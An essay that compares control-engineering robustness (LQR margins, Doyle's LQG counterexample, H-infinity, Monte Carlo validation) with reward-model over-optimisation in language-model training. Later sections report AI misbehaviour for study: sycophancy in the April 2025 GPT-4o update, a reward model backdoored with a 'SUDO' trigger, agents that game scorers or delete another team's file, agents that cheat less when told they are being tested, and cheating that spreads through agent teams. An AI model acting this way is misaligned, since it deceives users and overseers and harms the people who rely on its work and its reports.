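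Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the measured curves. They can't in Liu and Yu's experiment, where no score could exceed 9. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the independence assumption fails, because answers that a reward model greatly overrates may also tend to be bad. The harmful answer in the three-answer example is both bad and greatly overrated.

### Small distances and large changes

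The KL divergence gives little information about which answers have changed. For example, two new policies can each have a KL divergence of 0.15 from the three-answer reference model. The first raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.1 to 5 per cent and scales the other two down, which gives a true reward of 0.13. The second leaves the harmful answer alone and lowers the dull answer from 60 to 33 per cent in favour of the good one, which gives a true reward of 0.66.

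Long answers give the policy another way to change while incurring little penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The penalty for departing from the reference model adds up over tokens, but the reward depends only on the final answer. The policy can therefore earn the reward with the least penalty by leaving the reasoning almost unchanged and changing the few tokens at the end.

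Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/ref(y) under the new policy, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so the chi-squared divergence penalises making rare answers common much more heavily. For the two policies above, it is 2.40 and 0.30.

They prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference. Let c be the correlation between learned and true rewards under the reference policy, and G the gain in learned reward. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference,

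true gain ≥ (G - sqrt((1 - c²) × chi-squared)) / c

In the three-answer example, the bound for beta = 2 is a gain of 0.12, and the actual gain is 0.15. For beta = 1, the bound is -0.42 and the actual change is -0.40, so the bound gives good warning of the loss. But it is reliable only if c is correct. A team that checked 500 reference answers and missed the harmful one would find a correlation of 1, and the formula would then set the penalty to zero.

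In one language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best weight, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a small difference given that the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs.

The effect was larger in a simulated insulin controller. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions did not improve on the reference policy's score of -72,600. Penalising differences in how often the policy reached each combination of state and action raised the score to -48,900 with KL divergence and -47,600 with chi-squared, so most of the improvement came from including states in the penalty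 rather than from the choice of divergence. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single-turn text, but they can differ for agents that use tools, as they did here.

### What r and beta protect against

The two penalties are identical in one case. Suppose the cart's reference policy commands normally distributed random accelerations with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and a new policy changes only the mean, to u. The KL divergence is then u²/(2σ²), so a KL penalty with weight beta equals an LQR effort penalty ru² with r = beta/(2σ²).

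The resemblance is weaker for text. The effort penalty grows with the size of the push, and large pushes saturate the motor. The KL penalty grows with the change in an answer's probability, which may be unrelated to how harmful the answer is. An engineer can also use Bryson's rule to set r from the motor's limit, but no data sheet gives an acceptable KL divergence. Even a well-chosen beta may not suit the next reward model. If a retrained reward model doubled every score in the three-answer example, beta = 1 would have the effect that beta = 0.5 had before, and the true reward would fall from 0.19 to -4.19.

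The penalties also guard against different problems. The engineer needs r even if the cost is perfectly correct, because the motor would still saturate without it. Beta is needed mainly because the reward may be wrong, although the penalty also helps to preserve the reference model's other abilities. Some developers who train with automatic checks have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning using rule-based rewards and no KL term. Yu and colleagues removed the term when training models to produce long chains of reasoning, arguing that a large departure from the initial model is acceptable if the reasoning is better. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made relatively little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter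 model trained on problems with checkable answers.

Keeping the penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with checks that accept some wrong answers. In one setting, training was already making those wrong answers rarer. Raising the penalty's weight, beta, to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the reference model's mixture of right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

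## Robustness margins: an optimal controller can be fragile

The effort penalty helps keep a plant in the range where its linear model is roughly true, but some error always remains. A motor may push 10 per cent harder than its data sheet states, or respond a few hundredths of a second late. Two margins describe how much error of this kind a closed loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the range of factors m by which the effect of the input can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the largest shift in timing that the loop tolerates, measured in degrees of an oscillation's cycle, so 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications that require such margins in flight control to allow for modelling errors, wear and maintenance mistakes.

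If the reactor whose excess temperature grows on its own has cooling m times as strong as the engineer thinks, then dx/dt = x + mu, and the controller u = -Kx keeps it stable when m is greater than 1/K. LQR gives a gain K above 2 for any positive weight on temperature, so the reactor stays stable even if the cooling is half as strong as the engineer thinks, or stronger by any amount.

### Kalman's inequality

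Every LQR controller with one input has this tolerance. To see why, we can cut the loop where the command enters the plant and feed in a sine wave of angular frequency w. The state oscillates, the controller computes a command from it, and a wave of the same frequency comes back to the cut. Engineers write the returning wave as -L(jw) times the original. L(jw) is a complex number whose length gives the amplification and whose angle gives the shift in timing. If L(jw) = -1, the returning wave matches the original, so the oscillation would continue without the sine wave we fed in once we closed the loop again.

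Let g = (jwI - A)^-1 B be the state's response to the wave, so that L = Kg. Adding and subtracting jwP in the Riccati equation gives

(-jwI - A')P + P(jwI - A) + P B R^-1 B'P = Q

Now multiply by g on the right and by its conjugate transpose g* on the left. With one input, R is a number r and B'P = rK, so the equation becomes

r(L + L* + |L|²) = g*Qg

Adding r to both sides completes the square:

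r|1 + L(jw)|² = r + g*Qg

The last term is never negative, so |1 + L(jw)| is at least 1 at every frequency. This is Kalman's inequality, which can also be used to test whether a given controller is optimal for some cost function.

As w varies, L(jw) traces a curve that never comes within a distance of 1 of the point -1. By Nyquist's stability criterion, stability depends on how many times the curve winds around that point. Multiplying the plant's gain by m is equivalent to keeping the curve fixed and moving the point to -1/m. For any m above one half, the new point is between -2 and 0, inside the disc that the curve never enters, so the number of windings stays the same. A timing shift of θ degrees moves the point a distance of 2 sin(θ/2), which is less than 1 for any θ below 60 degrees. *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)* derives the same two margins.

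The proof works for any Q and R that satisfy the usual LQR conditions, so even an engineer who chooses poor weights gets these margins. But a large phase margin can still allow only a short delay. With q1 = 1 and q2 = 0, the cart has a phase margin of 65.5 degrees whatever the value of r. That corresponds to a delay of 0.74 seconds at r = 1 but only 0.07 seconds at r = 0.0001, because lowering r makes the loop faster and its cycles shorter.

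The cost must also contain no products of state and input, such as the -4.83xu term in the reactor's corrected cost. In an aircraft example from *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)*, the cost penalises how fast the roll torque changes. This introduces such a product, and both margins become very small.

With several inputs, errors can occur in more than one at once. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, credit P. K. Wong's 1975 master's thesis with proving the gain margin for simultaneous changes in every input. They credit Safonov and Athans with adding the 60-degree phase margin a year later. Lehtomaki's team shows that these guarantees require a diagonal R. Without one, the gain margin can be arbitrarily small.

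Checking one input at a time can miss the danger entirely. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with two states:

dx1/dt = -x1 + u1 + 50 u2

dx2/dt = -x2 + u2

The controller u1 = -x1, u2 = -x2 is stable, and either input can grow without limit. But if u1 also leaks into the second equation with a strength of just over 0.08, the loop becomes unstable. (This controller is not an LQR design. LQR with R equal to the identity matrix can produce the same closed-loop speeds without the weakness.)

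### Doyle's counterexample

Kalman's inequality assumes that the controller measures the whole state. Usually it has only a few noisy sensors, and a Kalman filter estimates the state from their readings. The filter simulates the plant and corrects the simulated state using the difference between the measured and predicted output. Feeding the estimate to the LQR gain gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which minimizes the average cost when the disturbances and noise are Gaussian. John Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

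Doyle's plant has two states, one input and one sensor:

dx1/dt = x1 + x2 + n

dx2/dt = x2 + mu + n

y = x1 + e

Here n is a random disturbance and e is sensor noise. The designer takes m to be 1. The cost is q(x1 + x2)² + u², and σ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the noise. The optimal controller applies u = -f(x1 + x2) to the estimated states, and the filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the prediction error, where

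f = 2 + sqrt(4 + q)

d = 2 + sqrt(4 + σ)

The complete loop has four states, two in the plant and two in the filter. It can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the loop's rates of growth or decay, is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m:

1 + (1 - m)df

d + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)df

Requiring both to be positive gives

1 - (d + f - 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

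Since d and f are always above 4, the range is widest as q and σ approach zero, when it runs from 0.875 to 1.0625. No choice of q and σ keeps the loop stable when the input is 7 per cent stronger than expected. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the true range can be narrower.

With q = σ = 60, both d and f are 10 and the upper limit is 1.01. At that limit the plant can rest at x1 = 101 and x2 = -101, far from its target of zero. The filter's estimates are 100 and -110, so the controller commands u = 100, exactly enough to hold the plant there. Substituting these numbers into the equations without the noise confirms this. If the input is any stronger, the state drifts away.

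The margins for q = 1 show how much the estimator costs, and how much depends on the disturbance the designer assumes.

| Design | Tolerated values of m | Phase margin (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | Above 0.47 | 61.8 |
| LQG with Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9.0 |
| LQG, disturbance on the second state only, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9.2 |
| The same, σ = 10^6 | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51.1 |
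| The same, σ = 10^12 | 0.47 to 167 | 61.4 |

If the designer assumes that the disturbance is very large and enters where the input does, the LQR margins return almost completely. With Doyle's original disturbance, raising σ to 10^12 lowers the upper limit on m to about 1.0000002. The plant isn't especially hard to control. A PID controller, which responds to the error, its integral and its rate of change, tolerates any m above 0.33 and has a phase margin of 46.1 degrees, but it tolerates only 0.08 seconds of delay, compared with 0.13 for Doyle's LQG design.

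MPC now often combines an optimal controller with an estimator, yet engineers seldom mention this problem. Reasonable weights may make it rare, but nobody seems to have settled the question, and there is some evidence on each side. Lehtomaki and colleagues plot a published LQG design with less than 10 degrees of phase margin, and warn that such designs can look quite reasonable in simulated responses. They also note that LQG sometimes has better margins than LQR. Most stability proofs for MPC don't help, because they assume perfect measurements of every state.

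### From submarines to H-infinity

Practical problems came before the theory. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study of an LQG controller for the Trident submarine, which made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results, and concluded that designers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify what the theory gave them. Safonov and Fan blame both failures on inadequate attention to stability margins. According to Lehtomaki's team, the Trident's depth controller became unstable when one of its two actuators saturated. A saturated actuator barely responds to further commands, so its effective gain can fall below one half, the lower limit that LQR allows for.

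One remedy, loop transfer recovery, is the change of disturbance in the table above. The designer adds fictitious noise at the plant's input when computing the filter, and increases it until the margins are acceptable. This works fully only if the plant does not initially move in the wrong direction. The noise level no longer describes any real disturbance, just as a tuned weight may not describe anyone's preferences. Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An Approach to the LQG/LTR Design Problem with Specifications*, explain that full recovery is impractical because the resulting controller reacts too strongly to sensor noise. Designers usually settle for partial recovery.

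H-infinity design makes the model's error part of the specification. It uses two functions of frequency:

S = 1/(1 + L)

T = L/(1 + L)

S is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback has acted. T determines how much model error the loop can survive. Suppose the true loop is L(1 + D), where D is the relative error in the model. Then

1 + L(1 + D) = (1 + L)(1 + TD)

and this cannot reach zero as long as |TD| is below 1. If the model may be wrong by 50 per cent at some frequency, |T| must be below 2 there. LQR always meets that requirement, since Kalman's inequality keeps |S| at or below 1, and S + T = 1. If the model may be wrong by 400 per cent, |T| must be below 0.25. |S| is then above 0.75, and feedback can remove less than a quarter of the disturbance.

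The engineer writes these requirements as two weights that vary with frequency, W1 on S and W2 on T, and asks for a controller that keeps both |W1 S| and |W2 T| below 1. *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (Kwakernaak, 1993) presents this as the mixed sensitivity problem, and the course text *Mixed sensitivity design* combines the two conditions into a single bound over all frequencies. *Modern loop shaping* (Johansson, 2013) starts from forbidden areas on a plot of the frequency response and converts them into weights. In an example from MathWorks, the maker of Matlab, W1 is about 33 at low frequencies, so feedback must reduce slow disturbances to roughly 3 per cent of their size.

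Here W2 represents how wrong the model might be, which engineers can estimate by testing the plant. The weights in an LQR cost do not represent this error. Mahinzaeim and Mehran judge H-infinity to be only moderately successful in practice, despite its mathematical maturity.

### A bound on errors in the reward

In single-turn text generation, the uncertain part is the reward, so the corresponding margin would say how wrong a reward model can be before optimising it does harm. A simple bound exists. Suppose the learned score of every possible answer is within ε of its true reward. Let policy 1 have the highest average score and policy 2 the highest average true reward. Then

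true reward of policy 1 ≥ score of policy 1 - ε

score of policy 1 ≥ score of policy 2

score of policy 2 ≥ true reward of policy 2 - ε

Combining the three lines shows that policy 1 loses at most 2ε in true reward. The loss can come arbitrarily close to that. With ε = 1, answers whose true rewards are 0 and 1.9 could have scores of 1 and 0.9, so the worse answer would score higher. An answer that leads by more than 2ε in score has the higher true reward. The proof also works if both objectives include the same KL penalty, but the bound then applies to true reward minus the penalty. For an agent that collects a reward at each of 50 steps, the errors can add up to a loss of 100ε.

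Adding a constant to every score does not affect the choice of answer, so ε can be the largest error after the shift that makes that error smallest. In the earlier example with three answers, the reward model was right about two and overrated the harmful one by 10. Lowering every score by 5 makes each error 5 in size, so the bound on the loss is 10. Always choosing the harmful answer actually loses 6.

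Developers cannot measure ε, because it is the largest error over all possible answers. They measure errors on a sample, and the average in that example was 0.01. If the harmful answer were ten times rarer and its error ten times larger, the average would stay the same, but the possible damage would be about ten times greater. Any average error above zero, however small, leaves this possible for some sets of data.

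An average error of *a* limits the loss if every answer has a probability of at least *p* of appearing in the data. No single error can then exceed *a/p*, so the loss is at most 2*a/p*. This bound is useless for text, because a particular answer of 100 tokens, each with a 50 per cent chance, has a probability of less than one in 10^30. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves general results of this kind. A low enough expected error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow the optimised policy to be bad. Penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy does not remove the problem.

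*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that prediction error is the wrong target for a reward model, and instead analyses the true reward of the policy trained with it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the original comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy has made more likely. Retraining the reward model this way every few policy updates improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot reveal the reward model's errors on kinds of answers that nobody compared.

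### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. As in Gao's experiments, a larger gold model supplied the true reward. In some runs they reversed 25 per cent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

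In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent over the average single reward model, and by about 75 per cent when the labels were noisy. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

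Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*, where they used human comparisons and looked at the answers themselves. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models with different seeds and fine-tuned five reward models from each, making 25. The largest reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out summaries, averaging 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

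Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. In best-of-n summarisation, a larger reward model rated the summaries they chose above the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. In the reinforcement-learning runs, evaluation with a separate language model showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with the larger reward model.

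The ensembles also failed where all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50 per cent of answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

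In the three-answer example, combining the scores can't fix an error that all the members share. If one of five members scores the harmful answer 5 and the other four correctly score it -5, the mean is -3 and the minimum is -5. If all five score it 5, the mean and the minimum are both 5 and the variance is zero, so each method returns the same wrong score as a single reward model.

Full ensembles also take a lot of computing resources, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes, and it proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs fewer. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to reduce the load, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared network or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Ensemble members that share most of their network seem likely to share more of their errors.

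Worst-case optimisation guarantees that a policy's average minimum score is a lower bound on its average true reward if, for every answer, at least one member's score is no higher than the true reward. The members' scores must also have a common zero, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. But nobody can check the first condition across all possible answers, and the lists and long summaries suggest that it fails in practice.

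No known guarantee for a learned reward resembles the LQR margins, which for a plant with one input follow from optimality alone, whichever valid Q and R the engineer chooses. H-infinity control is a fairer comparison, because it also requires someone to supply a bound on the model's error. An engineer can measure that error for a motor by driving it at one frequency after another and recording how far its response departs from the model. The error at each frequency does not grow because a controller relies on the model. A reward model's average error does grow as a policy trains against it, because training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Developers can bound this error in advance only where they have an exact check, such as a program that verifies a formal proof, and only for the property it checks.

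## Validating an objective by the behaviour it produces

When developers can't bound the error in a reward beforehand, they have to examine what the trained model does. Control engineers also test finished controllers, even those with guaranteed margins, because a guarantee covers only the equations in its proof. To validate a controller, they test the closed loop against requirements that were not terms of the cost. For instance, engineers can't infer from a low cost in the design model how the cart will behave with a slow motor.

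An engineer who adjusts the weights until the controller passes a test has made that test part of the objective. If a noisy test passes 5 per cent of bad controllers, and the engineer tries twenty, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The engineer therefore has to keep some requirements out of the tuning.

### From simulation to flight

Engineers usually begin validation with a fuller model than the one they used for the design. For NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Moon missions, they freeze the changing dynamics at points along the ascent and calculate gain and phase margins for a linear model at each point. They also simulate the whole ascent with nonlinear equations for movement along three axes and rotation about them. Johnson and McCullough describe several such simulators, which differ in detail and are used for purposes such as stage separation, structural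 loads and tests that include real hardware. Engineers can check the simulators against one another.

To pass, a typical design needs a gain margin of at least 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of at least 30 degrees when every parameter has its expected value. Engineers then run a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the test many times with randomly varied parameters. In those runs they may accept 3 decibels (a factor of 1.41) and 20 degrees, presumably because the varied parameters already include some of the errors that the margins are meant to cover. An LQR controller that measures the whole state automatically meets the stricter criteria. Doyle's LQG design with q = σ = 1 would fail, since it tolerates only about half a decibel of extra gain and 9 degrees of phase.

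The cart shows what random variation can reveal. Let T be the motor's lag, the time it takes to close 63 per cent of the gap between its present push and the commanded one. The closed loop's rates of growth or decay are then the roots of

T s³ + s² + k2 s + k1 = 0

and the loop is stable only if T is below k2/k1. With the gains from Bryson's rule, 20 and 7.48, the limit is 0.374 seconds. If the lag is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, a simulation at the average of 0.25 passes, but about 9 per cent of carts are unstable. Twenty random runs would miss the problem 17 per cent of the time. A hundred would miss it about once in 8,000 attempts.

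After n runs without a failure, an engineer can be 90 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below

1 - 0.1^(1/n)

This takes 230 runs for a limit of 1 per cent and 2,302 for a limit of 0.1 per cent. The calculation holds only if the random parameters match those of the real machines. If some motors have a lag of 0.6 seconds, runs with lags between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds will not reveal the failure, however many there are.

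Engineers can also test a controller in conditions that they left out of its design. The designers of a tiltrotor demonstrator tuned its controller on models of flight away from the ground, without uncertainty. They then checked its robustness to uncertain parameters when hovering near the ground, where the airflow is different. NASA also tested the part of the Space Launch System's controller that adapts during flight, using several kinds of stability analysis, Monte Carlo runs with wider variation than usual, and an extensive set of deliberately severe cases.

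Hardware tests come next, often with the flight computer connected to a simulated vehicle before anyone operates the real one. Test pilots then start at moderate speeds and altitudes and extend the range in steps. Engineers compare the measured response with the prediction at each step before allowing the next. A rocket's ascent can't be extended in steps this way, but NASA could make the first flight without a crew. On that flight, the adaptive controller performed as intended and responded as expected.

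### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers often measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons before training a policy against it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 with the addition of explicit measures of response length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt.

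A test like this checks the cost function but not the closed loop. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a rare harmful answer, the reward model correctly ranks 99.6 per cent of pairs of different answers sampled from the reference model. It correctly ranks only 2.2 per cent of such pairs when they are sampled from the policy trained with beta = 0.5, because nearly all of them include the harmful answer. Fluri's results on low average error and Krupa's experiments with fitted costs support the same conclusion.

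*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark that covers six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most questions the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. The scores correlated strongly with the quality of best-of-n sampling. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model could still do badly if it came from a different base model than the policy.

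Reinforcement learning can also be very slow when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores further apart can then work better for training.

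For a policy that gives a dull answer 60 per cent of the time and a good one 40 per cent, the initial upward push on the good answer is

0.4 × (its score - average score)

The push is 0.0024 if the scores are 0 and 0.01, and 0.24 if they are 0 and 1. Training therefore moves a hundred times as fast with the second reward model, even if that model misranks some answers that the policy almost never gives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove this difference, but might magnify noise. The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work badly for another, and no single accuracy figure can show this.

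*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test closer to a margin check, because it searches for a small change that reverses the result. The test starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and finds the five places in each answer that most affect the scores. GPT-4o then rewrites the text there, with instructions to preserve the meaning. These steps repeat until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. Another version of the test adds a warning to the end of the better answer and an endorsement to the end of the worse one. The table shows results for Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and each model's score on RewardBench 2.

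| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (%) | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Correct rankings flipped by paraphrase (%) | Flipped by added phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 87.0 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 83.0 | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| Beaver 7B | 27.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| Poisoned 7B | 41.8 | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |

Someone choosing among the four reward models by held-out accuracy on the original pairs would have picked the one that researchers had sabotaged. They had poisoned 10 per cent of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences, and inserting the word flipped 92.5 per cent of the rankings it had got right.

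Random paraphrases would probably flip fewer rankings than this search did. But training a policy is also a search for high scores, so it may find some of the same weaknesses. The rewrites also aren't always neutral. One added "Wow" to the start of a measured reply to someone who drinks to feel better, and a person might reasonably mark that down.

The paper also trains a classifier to detect the altered pairs from a reward model's internal activity. On the Llama-based Skywork model, the classifier was 94.6 per cent accurate when GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, as in its training data, but 72.5 per cent accurate when Claude wrote them. The lower figure is a better estimate of its accuracy on paraphrases from a new source.

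### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A widely used language model can pass most of its tests and still behave badly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

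OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The company did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and each of three changes favours flattery by 0.4 points. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Lehtomaki's two-input loop had a similar weakness, which tests of one input at a time could not find.

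OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the model.

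The A/B test was only partly independent of the training, because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would score well on both the training reward and the test, so a good test result was weak evidence that the new reward signal was safe to use.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an early "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

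Aircraft developers treat pilots' informed opinions as test results. Pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), and engineers can agree on the required rating before the flight. A tester who thinks a language model feels slightly off has no comparable scale, so the objection is easier to overrule.

### How often agents cheat

Agents can corrupt a test by satisfying its check without doing the task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example,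 an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

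Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The differences between the top and the bottom are far too large to be chance. Gray Swan built the scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates may not match those in everyday work. It pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

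*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute points out that a model can appear to have a capability when it has only exploited the test. An engineer would compare this to a controller that can push its position sensor instead of moving the object being measured.

Telling a model that it is in a test may also change the result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The finding is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and a single environment, which was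 designed to tempt models into cheating. If it holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence about ordinary use. A cart's friction, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. Controllers can be built to behave differently in a test, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars, but engineers had to program that deliberately.

Agents can also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

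The effect also outlasted the original task. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no shared record to copy from, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 per cent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent for the rest. Developers who plan to run agents in teams therefore need to test them in teams.

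### Simulated people and unknown operating ranges

Independent requirements, tests of the trained model and gradual release all transfer directly from control engineering, because none of them requires equations for the plant. OpenAI used a form of each in April 2025 but made a mistake with each. No requirement covered sycophancy, the A/B test used a signal that was also part of the reward, and the full release took only two days.

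Monte Carlo analysis is harder to copy because it needs a simulator that people have reason to trust. NASA can measure a rocket's mass and thrust, and correct the simulator if its predictions don't match a flight. Developers of language models can have another model play the user and vary the user's mood, knowledge and requests at random. But nobody has measured the right ranges for these, and a simulated user may not react to months of flattery as a person would. Language models that act as judges also miss some failures, like the judge in Liu and Yu's experiment that gave high marks to needless refusals. Simulated users are still useful for finding failures, but thousands of runs without a failure would not support the kind of confidence limit that 2,302 runs give for the cart.

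Engineers also know the conditions in which a controller will operate. An aircraft has approved ranges of speed and altitude, and Stenger and colleagues advise choosing test runs that closely resemble the controller's actual task. A chatbot's uses keep changing after release. OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and admitted that this had not been a primary focus, so users had moved beyond the conditions it had tested most carefully. Developers can narrow an agent's range of uses by restricting its tools and permissions, but a general chatbot has to respond to whatever people ask.

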